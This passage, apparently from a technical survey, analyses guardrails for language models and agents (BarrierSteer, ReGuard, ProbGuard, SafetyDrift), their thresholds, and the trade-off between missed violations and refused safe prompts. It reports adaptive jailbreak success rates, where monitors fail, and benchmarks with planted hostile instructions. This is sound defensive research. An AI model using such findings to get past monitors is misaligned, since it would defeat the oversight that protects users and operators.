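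In these terms α is a rate. Raising the rate made the refund guardrail looser, but it makes BarrierSteer stricter because BarrierSteer intervenes only outside the safe set, where a higher rate forces h to recover faster.

The published equations also suggest why a very small α can have a large effect. BarrierSteer calculates the required change from the score of the new hidden state but applies it to the previous state. Suppose h was 1 at the last token and would now be −2, and h is roughly linear in between. With α = 0.01, the correction must raise h by 0.02 from its previous value of 1, so the new score is about 1.02. Starting from the previous state cancels the fall to −2, and α adds only 0.02. If the previous state also scored −2, the same α would raise the score only to −1.98, while α = 1 would raise it to 0.

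### What a higher α costs

Tran and colleagues tested seven values of α on four models. The table gives their results, in percent, for Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the four. The fixed attacks are the nine kinds used in training, applied to the 80 new behaviours. The adaptive attack searches for weaknesses in the defended model. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K contains maths word problems.

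| α | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 66.5 | 45.9 | 11.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 69.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 |
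| 0.5 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 74.1 | 40.5 | 9.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

Even the smallest value of α stops almost all of the fixed attacks, so raising it makes little difference against them. Against the adaptive attack, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the success rate by more than half while refusals barely change. Raising α further to 0.1 halves the success rate again but doubles the refusals. At α = 1, the model refuses about three in four safe prompts.

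The mathematics score falls by almost half even at the smallest α, so the paper's claim that steering preserves general ability doesn't hold for this model. SaP, an earlier method that steers hidden states with linear boundaries, scored about the same (12.6), so the drop may come from something the two methods share.

The other three models react differently. Each cell in the next table gives the adaptive attack's success rate and then the share of safe prompts refused.

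| Model | No steering | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 / 28.0 | 73.0 / 35.0 | 53.0 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 33.8 | 67.0 / 34.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 74.0 / 20.4 | 61.3 / 15.5 | 19.6 / 21.0 | 11.3 / 68.3 | 7.3 / 57.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 72.0 / 41.6 | 18.7 / 43.6 | 1.6 / 43.4 | 2.0 / 44.8 | 3.3 / 49.1 |

For Llama-2-7B, α = 0.1 stops nearly all adaptive attacks with little downside. For Ministral-8B, 0.1 also works well, but at 0.2 the share of safe prompts refused more than triples and the GSM8K score drops from 62.6% to 10.3%. For Gemma-2-9B, no value gives good protection against the adaptive attack, although fixed attacks never succeed at α = 0.01 or above. These figures are averages over repeated training runs, and some vary widely between runs. For example, the refusal rate for Ministral-8B at 0.2 has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

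An operator therefore can't transfer a value of α from one model to another. The paper's main comparison seems to reflect this. The text gives α = 0.01 for all four models, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match the results at 0.1. The difference is large for Ministral, where fixed attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time at 0.1 and 8.6% at 0.01.

The direction of the correction also matters, so the slope of h, which determines it, contains useful information beyond whether a state is unsafe. In a test on Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues used h only to detect unsafe states and applied a correction in a fixed direction. Fixed attacks still succeeded 12.5% or 18.2% of the time, depending on the type of correction, compared with 19.5% without steering and 0% with BarrierSteer.

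### A threshold inside the combining formula

BarrierSteer can also combine barrier functions trained separately for different harms. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 categories, such as fraud and violence, and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B. Without steering, 22.8% of responses were harmful. A single barrier function reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

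The combining formula contains a constant κ, and its value affects how strict the result is. If all 14 functions give the same score h, the combined score is

h − ln(14)/κ.

The formula subtracts only 0.05 when κ = 50, but about 264 when κ = 0.01, the value used for the 0.9% result. With κ = 0.01, fourteen scores of 10 give a combined score of −254. BarrierSteer calculates its correction from the combined score, so a small κ works like a much stricter level and can make the correction far stronger than the individual scores require. With κ = 50, the harmful share was 7.6%, worse than with a single barrier function.

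Combining the functions seems to help even without this shift, since a slower variant that enforces all 14 conditions separately reached 1.8%. But these results cover only harmful responses, not refusals of safe prompts. They all used α = 1, the value at which Qwen2-1.5B refused 77% of safe prompts in the HarmBench experiment. That experiment used different barrier functions, so the 77% may not carry over, but the setup that reached 0.9% could still have refused many safe prompts.

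### From a safe hidden state to a safe text

Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer offers no worst-case guarantee. Their theorem covers a single step and assumes that a simple local model describes how the hidden state moves. A state that starts outside the learned safe set moves toward it, but may still be outside after the correction.

BarrierSteer gives two reasons why a perfect guarantee is unrealistic. First, the training data are finite, while the number of possible texts and hidden states is enormous, so the learned barrier function h can't certify every path the model might take. Second, a hidden state doesn't fully determine what the final text will mean. BarrierSteer checks the state at layer 20, and the later layers and the choice of tokens can still turn a state that h scores as safe into an unsafe text.

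Another gap arises because the same classifier labelled the training responses and decided whether the test attacks succeeded. If it consistently mistakes some kind of harmful text for safe, h learns the same mistake and the measured success rate doesn't reveal it.

Tran and colleagues reply that an approximate safe set is still useful. They cite recent work in which classifiers of hidden states performed well enough for use in the safety systems of leading models, and their own reductions in successful attacks. The classifier results support using hidden states to detect harmful output, but correcting those states is a further step. Tran and colleagues don't consider BarrierSteer ready for production.

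Their own results support the reply more for some models than for others. With α = 0.1, the adaptive attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B fell from 72% to 1.6%, which is valuable protection even without a proof. Against Gemma-2-9B, the rate fell only from 70% to 53%, even though the fixed attacks no longer worked. The attack may have found hidden states that h wrongly scored as safe, or the corrections may have been too weak to change the text. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

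## Guardrails that predict the chance of staying safe

BarrierSteer's function h separates the hidden states of safe responses from those of unsafe ones, but its training doesn't test what can still happen from a given state. Other guardrails score a state by what could happen after it. ReGuard estimates how safe the future can be if the guardrail takes over and acts as well as possible. ProbGuard estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe if it continues as usual. These two estimates can differ widely for the same state.

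### The best possible future and the likely one

Suppose the shopping agent has a budget of 50 dollars, two removals left and a cart totaling 80 dollars, with items at 20, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5. If it chooses well, it can finish 5 dollars under budget. If it instead removes items at random, its chance of success is 24%, because only 5 of the 21 possible pairs bring the total to 50 dollars or less. The table shows both measures after the first removal.

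| First item removed | Best final result | Chance that a random second removal meets the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 under budget | 67% |
| 15 | 5 under budget | 33% |
| 10 | exactly on budget | 17% |
| 5 | 5 over budget | 0% |

A guardrail that checks only whether success is still possible blocks the removal of a 5-dollar item and allows the removal of any other. A guardrail that requires at least a 50% chance of success allows only the removal of the 20-dollar item. Checking only whether success is possible makes sense if the guardrail can make the second removal itself. If the agent has to make that removal, requiring a 50% chance is more realistic.

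Control engineers call the first measure a safety value function, written V. At each state, V is the lowest safety margin that will occur from then on, given the best possible actions. The refund guardrail calculated something similar, the least room that would be left under a fixed fallback, but V uses the best of all possible fallbacks.

An exact V is also a barrier function, at least in a deterministic system. The best action never lowers V, because the lowest margin over the remaining steps can only stay the same or rise with each step. So wherever V ≥ 0, some action satisfies the discrete barrier condition for every rate γ. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which any guardrail could keep the system, while an ordinary barrier function may protect only part of that set.

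### ReGuard's learned score and its fallback

Nobody can calculate V exactly for an agent that reads web pages or descriptions of a road, so Pandya and colleagues train ReGuard, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, to estimate it. In the driving task, the model reads a text description of the car's position, heading and distances from obstacles. The possible actions are steering right, going straight and steering left, labelled A, B and C. Training adjusts the scores the model uses to choose its next token, so that the score for each letter estimates the lowest margin the car will reach if it takes that action and then drives as safely as it can.

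This estimate is written Q. Without chance, it satisfies

Q(now, action) = min(margin after the action, best Q available after that).

The equation lets the model learn about distant consequences from single steps. If every action available in the next state leads to a crash, the best Q there is negative, and so is the Q of any action that leads to that state. Repeated training spreads these negative values back to earlier decisions. In the driving task, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, so the training signal comes from simulated outcomes rather than from a judgement about whether a text sounds dangerous.

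ReGuard runs the agent's proposed action if its Q is above zero, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q. Suppose Q is −0.2 for turning right, 0.1 for driving straight and 0.4 for turning left. ReGuard lets the agent drive straight, but replaces a right turn with a left turn. The safety filter for accelerations chooses the permitted action closest to the proposal, but ReGuard doesn't need to measure the distance between actions because it substitutes the safest one.

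The learned zero can differ from the true boundary even after successful training. To make the learning process settle, Pandya and colleagues use a discounted equation:

Q = (1 − d) · margin + d · min(margin, best next Q),

with d = 0.99. Suppose a car keeps a margin of 1 for several steps before an unavoidable failure with a margin of −0.1. With k safe steps before the failure, the score works out at 1 − 1.1 × 0.99^k. It is still negative for k = 9 but positive for k = 10, so a threshold of zero would approve an action that makes failure certain. In the driving task the car must also reach the end of the track, and the formula has an extra term for that goal. The extra term pulls the score down, so discounting makes the driving guardrail more cautious.

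### What the driving test compares

Pandya and colleagues first had each recovery policy drive without an agent to supervise. The "privileged" policy in the table received the true state of the simulation and served as an upper bound. The two "single-answer" policies learned from a reward for each separate answer. One policy's reward reflected the privileged policy's choices, and the other's came from a language model judge.

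| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Single-answer, privileged labels | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Single-answer, judge's labels | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, prompted only | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard beat the policy trained on the judge's labels by 33 percentage points. The judge's prompt also asked whether the action would keep the car safe in future, so foresight alone doesn't explain the gap. The judge often answered wrongly, and with correct labels, the same single-answer training did slightly better than ReGuard. ReGuard's practical advantage is that it learned from outcomes in a simulator, without a privileged expert to supply labels. It does need the simulator, which many agent tasks don't have.

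ReGuard's rates of 1% for unnecessary blocks (the paper's "conservativeness") and 44% for missed violations use different standards. A block counts as unnecessary if the best available recovery policy could have kept the car safe after the action, while a violation counts as missed if ReGuard's own recovery policy did not keep the car safe. A better recovery policy might therefore have prevented some of the missed violations. The learned score overestimates how well ReGuard's own policy will keep the car safe. A threshold above zero might compensate, but the driving table gives results only for zero.

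ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the three language-model agents that the guardrails supervised. A classifier that stopped the run at a sign of danger had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash. Agents supervised by this classifier completed no more runs than unguarded agents, and a moving car can't be stopped this way.

The fallback also works less well when someone else has to carry it out. In another experiment, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a language model playing a human driver. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the experiment tested how well it could persuade the driver. With an ordinary driver, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%, even though ReGuard intervened at 72.4% of the steps.

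The evidence from shopping is weaker. ReGuard kept the cart within budget in seven of eight test cases, compared with five for the model it was trained from. GPT-4o also managed seven without special training.

### ProbGuard's chain of states

ProbGuard uses records of what an agent has done before to predict its chance of staying safe. Wang and Sun (2025) introduced the method in *Pro2Guard* and renamed it ProbGuard in a 2026 revision. They describe each state by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot that might put a fork in a microwave, the facts are whether the fork is inside and whether the microwave is on. The state is unsafe when both are true.

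ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state. If 31 of 184 recorded moves out of the starting state led to a certain state, the estimated probability of that move is about 17%. ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every possible move so that rare moves don't get a probability of zero, but it still excludes moves that make no sense. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

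A made-up chain shows how these counts give a long-run risk. From the starting state, the robot finishes its task with a probability of 60%, puts the fork in the microwave with 10%, and otherwise stays where it is. With the fork inside, it switches the microwave on with a probability of 20%, takes the fork out again with 30%, and otherwise waits. Let p be the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state from the start, and q the same probability with the fork inside. Then

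p = 0.3p + 0.1q

q = 0.5q + 0.3p + 0.2.

The solution is p = 0.0625 and q = 0.4375, so the chance of staying safe is about 94% at the start and 56% once the fork is in the microwave. ProbGuard intervenes when this chance is below θ. At θ = 0.9, it lets the robot start and intervenes once the fork is inside. At θ = 0.95, it intervenes in every run before the robot has done anything. At θ = 0.5, it never intervenes before the robot reaches the unsafe state. Every value of θ between about 0.57 and 0.93 gives the same behaviour, because no state in the chain has a chance of staying safe in that range.

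This risk is the tightest possible barrier function for the chain. It equals 1 at the unsafe state, and its average value after the next step equals its current value. It therefore satisfies the supermartingale condition behind the risk bound with k = 0, and the bound is exact for the chain. The bound may not hold for the agent if the chain describes the agent incorrectly.

ProbGuard also checks the state the agent has reached, not its next action. This works for the fork because the robot passes through a warning state before the dangerous one. An assistant that can leak a file with a single email may pass through no such state. The guardrail would then have to either intervene in a state where most actions are harmless or leave the risk in place.

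### What a stricter θ costs

Wang and Sun tested a household robot controlled by a language model on tasks with hazards such as the fork. The next table gives the share of runs that became unsafe and the share that completed the task when ProbGuard responded to predicted risk by halting the robot. The 2025 version states thresholds as maximum risks, so its 0.1 is θ = 0.9 here. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the drop in completed runs from the row above divided by the drop in unsafe runs, both in percentage points.

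| θ | Unsafe | Completed | Completion points lost per unsafe point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | |
| 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 3.8 |

Each of the first three steps reduces the number of completed tasks by about one for every unsafe run it prevents, while the last step reduces it by almost four. An operator who would give up two completed tasks to prevent one unsafe run should therefore stop at 0.7.

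The 3.8 ratio is rough. The percentages in the table all match whole numbers of runs out of 192, and if that was the total, the last step prevented only five unsafe runs and lost 19 completions. A few runs either way would change the ratio considerably. The drop in completion rate may also overstate the loss of useful work, because a run can count as both completed and unsafe, as when a robot is told to heat a fork in the microwave and does it.

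The 2025 paper's abstract reports "up to 80.4% task completion" for a gentler form of intervention, but this is a share of the tasks that the robot completed without a monitor. As a share of all runs, the figure is 47.74%.

AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based guardrail from the same group, reduced the unsafe share to 19.79% with no loss of completed tasks. It did better on both measures than halting at θ = 0.3 or 0.5, so predicting and halting is worthwhile only for an operator who needs a lower unsafe share than AgentSpec's rules can achieve.

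### Halting and re-prompting

In the gentler intervention, ProbGuard returns control to the language model with a description of its current state and the reason the predicted risk is too high, and the model reconsiders its plan. At θ = 0.9, this re-prompting gave an unsafe rate of 14.07% and a completion rate of 47.74%.

No halting threshold in the table comes close to that combination. With halting at 0.3, the agent completed about as many tasks but had twice as many unsafe runs. An operator could reach an unsafe rate of 14.07% by halting at 0.5 in some runs and 0.7 in others, but the agent would complete only about 32% of the tasks. Changing the response instead of the threshold raised completion by about 16 percentage points at the same unsafe rate.

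Re-prompting still allowed more than five times as many unsafe runs as halting at the same θ. The language model may misinterpret the warning or repeat its plan in another form. Where one failure would be very damaging, halting at 0.9 can still be the better choice.

The gain from re-prompting doesn't prove that the risk estimates were good. Zhao and colleagues tested this for predictive guardrails in office tasks by replacing the content of the predictions. One agent's rule-keeping score rose from 76.8 out of 100 without predictions to 85.1 when predictions could block actions. When the guardrail sent irrelevant text instead of its explanations, the score rose another 3.5 points, but task completion fell by 10.5 points. With inverted predictions, the rule-keeping score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7.

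Part of the safety gain in such systems therefore comes from the interruption itself, because an agent that has to stop and revise its plan takes fewer risky actions regardless of the message's content. To show how much ProbGuard's predictions contribute, Wang and Sun would need to test a version that re-prompts equally often but at random moments.

A predictor that could only advise agents, not block their actions, was even less effective. When Zhao and colleagues let agents choose whether to consult a predictor, the agents changed their action after 88% to 95% of consultations in the office tasks, but the rate of safety improvement was between 0% and 20%, depending on the model.

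Results for SafePred are more favourable. Chen and colleagues report that the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 51.2% to 96.4% on WASP, a test with hostile instructions planted in web pages, and from 22.7% to 34.0% on a test of long-term risks. SafePred and a generic defence both achieved perfect compliance on the second test, but the generic defence completed only 2.3% of the tasks within the policy.

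### Warnings that always come

Wang and Sun also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model to drive. They tested seven traffic scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The warning times here come from the 2025 version, and the false-alarm figures come from the revision.

| θ | Scenarios with a warning | Median warning time | Safe runs with a false alarm |
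|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 of 7 | 0.35 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 1.8 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 7 of 7 | 15.8 seconds | 100% |

With the threshold θ set to 0.7, ProbGuard predicted every violation, in one case almost 39 seconds ahead. But it also raised an alarm in every safe run, so neither the detection rate nor the warning time shows that it can tell unsafe runs from safe ones. At 0.5, the alarms distinguish between them somewhat, but three in four safe runs still trigger one, and in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation.

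The published probabilities for the collision scenario help explain this pattern. With no pedestrian or priority vehicle ahead, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision is 0.53 for a car that is almost stationary and 0.58 for one that is moving. With a priority vehicle ahead of a moving car, it is 0.43. All three are below 0.7, so ordinary driving sets off the alarm at that threshold. At 0.5, only the state with a priority vehicle sets it off, and at 0.3 none of the three does.

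### Thirty runs and a few yes-or-no facts

These estimates rest on little data. In the revised version, Wang and Sun learn each chain from 30 recorded runs. If each run has a 5% chance of an accident, about one in five sets of 30 runs will contain none. In those sets, the estimate depends mainly on the constant added to the counts, so it isn't precise enough for a threshold of 0.95.

The paper gives a formal bound on how many observations are enough for a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which means that, with a chosen confidence, the predicted risk differs from the true risk by no more than a chosen error. An example in the 2025 version uses a chain with ten states, an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 99%. One state in that chain needs about 1,087 recorded moves. Thirty runs would supply that many only if each passed through the state 36 times on average.

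The revised bound is stricter because small errors can grow over a long run. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of an accident at each step. Its long-run risk is 1/5, or 20%. If the estimated chance of an accident per step is 2% instead, the estimated long-run risk is 2/6, or 33%. A one-point error in the chance per step becomes a 13-point error in the long-run risk. The experiments use fewer runs than the bound requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover the chains that produced the results.

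More data wouldn't fix a description that leaves out something important. In the collision scenario, any car faster than 0.5 kilometres per hour counts as moving, so a car creeping forward and one at full speed get the same probability of a collision. The chain is also specific to the agent that produced the runs, so the old counts may no longer describe what the agent does if its language model or instructions change.

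### Office agents and the need for a time limit

Wang and Sun left out assistants that work with email, calendars and banking, because the standard tests for them involve little randomness. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applied a similar chain to such assistants. They recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. Their state combines the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert each combination into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated.

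In Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain, the probability of an eventual violation is 1 from every state. They conclude that every agent will violate safety if left unsupervised for long enough, but this follows from their chain having no state for a finished task, so the modelled agent keeps working until it commits a violation. The made-up fork chain has such a state, and its risk at the start is only about 6%. Without a state for a finished task, a guardrail needs a time limit on its prediction, and Dhodapkar and Pishori use the probability of a violation within the next few steps.

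A statistical test clearly rejected the assumption that the present state is enough to predict the next one. Adding the previous state raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%, but did not change the monitor's detection or false alarm rates.

The monitor detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs. However, the kind of task explains most of the monitor's performance. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 on data handling, but only 6 of 157 on system administration and debugging did.

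Flagging every run in the first two categories, regardless of the agent's behaviour, would therefore catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%) across the full data. The monitor did about as well on its test set. The labels may partly explain the sharp divide between categories, because the labelling software couldn't check whether an agent had removed the sensitive details before sending an email. A harder test would compare runs within one category, where the monitor has to distinguish a careful agent from a careless one.

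## Choosing the threshold by its errors and their costs

A guardrail's operator has to choose a threshold, whether the score comes from weighted rules, hidden states or a Markov chain. Each threshold results in a rate of missed violations and a rate of unnecessary blocks. In the made-up example below, a judge has scored ten actions proposed by an office assistant.

| Action | Safety score | Truth |
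|---|---|---|
| Look up a meeting | 0.98 | Safe |
| Reply to a colleague | 0.92 | Safe |
| Pay the usual supplier | 0.85 | Safe |
| Send the customer list to a former partner | 0.75 | Unsafe |
| Pay a new supplier | 0.70 | Safe |
| Delete old drafts | 0.60 | Safe |
| Pay the same invoice again | 0.45 | Unsafe |
| Send an employee her own payslip | 0.40 | Safe |
| Make a private folder public | 0.20 | Unsafe |
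| Send a password to a stranger | 0.05 | Unsafe |

An action runs if its score reaches the threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the last four.

| Threshold | Missed violations | Unnecessary blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 0.3 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.65 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 0.8 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

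The error curve plots the share of violations missed against the share of safe actions blocked for every possible threshold. Statisticians usually plot the share of violations caught instead of the share missed and call the result an ROC curve. Some thresholds are plainly bad choices. Here, a threshold of 0.65 blocks one more safe action than 0.5 does without catching any more violations.

The curve also depends on who decides which actions are unsafe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 of them safe, while the "cautious" one rated 45 safe.

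### What a threshold can't fix

The score ranks the actions, and the threshold only sets where to divide that ranking. In the example, the customer list ranks above three safe actions, so any threshold that stops it also stops the payment to the new supplier, the deletion of the drafts and the payslip. Rescaling the score doesn't help, because the order stays the same. A better curve requires a score that ranks the actions differently.

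*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between trading one kind of error for the other and changing the trade-off itself. Its guardrail stores prohibitions learned from harmful tasks and exemptions learned from similar harmless ones. With the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, it refused 89.2% of harmful requests and 9.1% of benign ones. Removing the exemptions raised both figures, to 94.3% and 25.0%, much as a stricter threshold would. Storing the rules in a flat list instead of a tree increased both kinds of error, as the guardrail refused fewer harmful requests (48.9%) and more benign ones (37.3%).

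Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested whether guard models rank unsafe agent runs as more dangerous than safe ones. They used pairs of recorded runs with identical messages and an identical final tool call. In one run of each pair, the tool's specification lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. Three existing guard models gave the unsafe run the higher danger score no more often than chance, so no threshold on those scores could have separated the pairs. But a simple linear readout of the guards' internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

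Jiao and Anderson's own guardrail, TACIT, uses such readouts. On six benchmarks, its average macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe classes, was 86.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. On benchmarks left out of its training, the scores were closer, at 65.7 against 61.1, so much of the improvement may not carry over to new kinds of task.

### The best test for a given rate of unnecessary blocks

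Suppose an operator accepts blocking 10% of safe actions and wants to miss as few violations as possible. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933. Their test uses the likelihood ratio, which is how often some evidence occurs among unsafe actions divided by how often it occurs among safe ones. The test blocks actions from the highest ratio down until it has blocked 10% of safe actions.

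| Judge's safety score | Share of unsafe actions | Share of safe actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Middle | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| High | 20% | 85% | 0.24 |

A judge could produce this hypothetical pattern if many harmless commands look alarming. Turan's test set contains several such commands, including one that forcibly deletes a folder of downloaded packages.

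An ordinary threshold blocks the low scores first, which uses the whole 10% allowance for blocked safe actions and catches 30% of the violations. The Neyman–Pearson test blocks the middle scores first, which uses 5% and catches 50% of the violations. It uses the other 5% to block a random half of the low-scoring actions, which catches another 15%, for a total of 65%. Any other test would have to replace some of these blocks with blocks on scores that have a lower ratio, which catch fewer violations for each safe action blocked.

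If the likelihood ratio always rises as the safety score falls, a simple threshold on the score is the best test. Ray applies this result to guardrails and concludes that no rule or combination of judges using the same information can beat this curve. Extra information, such as the agent's history, can improve the curve but doesn't always.

This result assumes that blocking doesn't change what the agent proposes next. In practice a blocked agent often tries something else, so error rates on recorded actions may not predict the outcome of whole tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) measured both in *OSGuard*. Their best guardrail, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified 79.9% of 324 single actions. It then supervised an agent on 45 computer tasks with hidden hazards, such as unrelated browsing history that the agent should not delete.

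Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent again completed 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell to 15. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had succeeded without it. The agent's reactions to blocks could explain this result, but so could the guardrail's much lower accuracy on single actions taken from these harder tasks.

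### The cost rule

To choose a point on the curve, the operator has to compare the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that an action is a violation, C_miss the cost of allowing a violation and C_block the cost of stopping a safe action. On average, allowing the action costs p · C_miss and blocking it costs (1 − p) · C_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

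If a miss is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary block, the guardrail should block any action whose probability p of being unsafe is above 1%. With 1 − p as the safety score, the threshold is 0.99. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to computer security alerts, but also escalates very uncertain alerts that fall slightly short of the cut-off.

C_block depends on what happens after a block. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 euros. If a block ends a task worth 10 euros, the break-even probability is about 1%. If it only causes a retry that costs 10 cents, the break-even probability is about 0.01%. Anthropic reports that a false block in auto mode usually leads to a single retry, so a guardrail that lets the agent continue can be much stricter.

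The rule requires a true probability, meaning that about 2 in 100 actions rated at 2% are violations. A barrier score such as the refund agent's h isn't a probability, and neither is ShieldAgent's comparison of rule weights. Even a judge model's number between 0 and 1 may not match the actual frequency of violations.

Suppose a judge assigns a risk of 0.5% to a group of actions, but 3% of them are violations. If allowing a violation costs 99 and blocking a safe action costs 1, the rule allows actions with a risk below 1%, so it allows these. The average cost is 0.03 × 99 = 2.97 per action, whereas blocking them would have cost 0.97 × 1 = 0.97.

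An operator without true probabilities can instead add up the costs on labelled examples and choose the threshold with the lowest total. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does this for robots that can hand a decision to a fallback. When an error cost little compared with a handover, the best policy was to accept every prediction. When an error cost 20 times as much as a handover, the best policy was to hand over any decision whose uncertainty exceeded 0.236.

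### Rare violations

The cheapest threshold also depends on how common violations are. If a share π of all actions is unsafe, the average cost per action is

π · (missed share) · C_miss + (1 − π) · (unnecessarily blocked share) · C_block.

On the office assistant's ten actions, 40% of which are unsafe, a cost ratio of 99 clearly favours the threshold of 0.8, which misses no unsafe actions. But if only 1% of actions in ordinary use are unsafe, the same ratio gives both error rates equal weight. Their sum is 0.50 at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8 but 0.42 at 0.5, so 0.5 is now the best choice. A threshold chosen on a test set with many unsafe actions is likely to be too strict in ordinary use.

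This effect was strong in Turan's study, where letting the worst actions through was penalized 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. The policy with the lowest penalty sent almost everything to a person. However, 83 of the 125 actions were labeled dangerous, and many were deliberately difficult.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare unsafe trajectories are. In one test where ShieldAgent was 90.4% accurate, it caught about 86% of the unsafe trajectories and flagged 5.6% of the safe ones. If 1% of trajectories were unsafe, 10,000 trajectories would include 100 unsafe ones and 9,900 safe ones. At the same rates, ShieldAgent would flag 86 of the unsafe ones and 554 of the safe ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. For at least half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, it could flag no more than about 0.9% of safe trajectories.

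This calculation assumes that the 86% weights safe and unsafe cases equally and that both error rates stay the same outside the test. The 1% is only an illustration. The assumption of stable error rates is the most doubtful, because real violations may be subtler than planted attacks and everyday safe actions may be easier to recognise.

Auto mode's error rates vary greatly between tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested it on tasks designed to leave the permitted scope or the risk unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of that study, auto mode missed 81.0% of violations and blocked 19.8% of safe actions. Anthropic's own figures were 17% and 0.4%, on different sets of actions.

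### Long tasks

A small error rate per action can interrupt a large share of tasks. If a guardrail unnecessarily blocks 5% of safe actions and the errors are independent, a task of 20 safe actions has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of finishing without a block, so the guardrail interrupts 64% of such tasks. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need an error rate of about 0.26% per action. At auto mode's 0.4%, about a third of tasks with 100 checked actions would contain an unnecessary block.

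Errors are often not independent, though. If the guardrail often wrongly flags uses of one tool, its errors will cluster in the tasks that use that tool. At an average of 5% per action, the share of 20-action tasks interrupted could be as low as 5%, if every action in those tasks was wrongly flagged, or as high as 100%, if each task had exactly one error. *StepGuard* (2026) gives some evidence of clustering. Of the 307 safe examples that its guardrail wrongly flagged, 134 involved the harmless use of a sensitive tool.

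Retries increase the number of missed violations in a similar way. If each check independently misses 10% of violations, an agent that attempts five violations gets at least one through 41% of the time. This is a reason to limit how often an agent may retry after a block.

### Separate thresholds for reversible and irreversible actions

The cost rule sets different break-even probabilities for actions with different consequences. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, each with a 3% chance of being a violation. For 80 of them, the damage is reversible and a miss is 5 times as bad as an unnecessary block, so the break-even probability is about 17%. For the other 20, the damage is irreversible and a miss is 99 times as bad, so the break-even probability is 1%.

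| Policy | Expected cost, in unnecessary blocks |
|---|---|
| Allow everything | 71.4 |
| Block everything | 97.0 |
| Allow reversible actions and block irreversible ones | 31.4 |

All 100 actions have the same probability, so a single cut-off has to allow or block them all. Separate cut-offs reduce the expected cost by more than half without requiring a better score.

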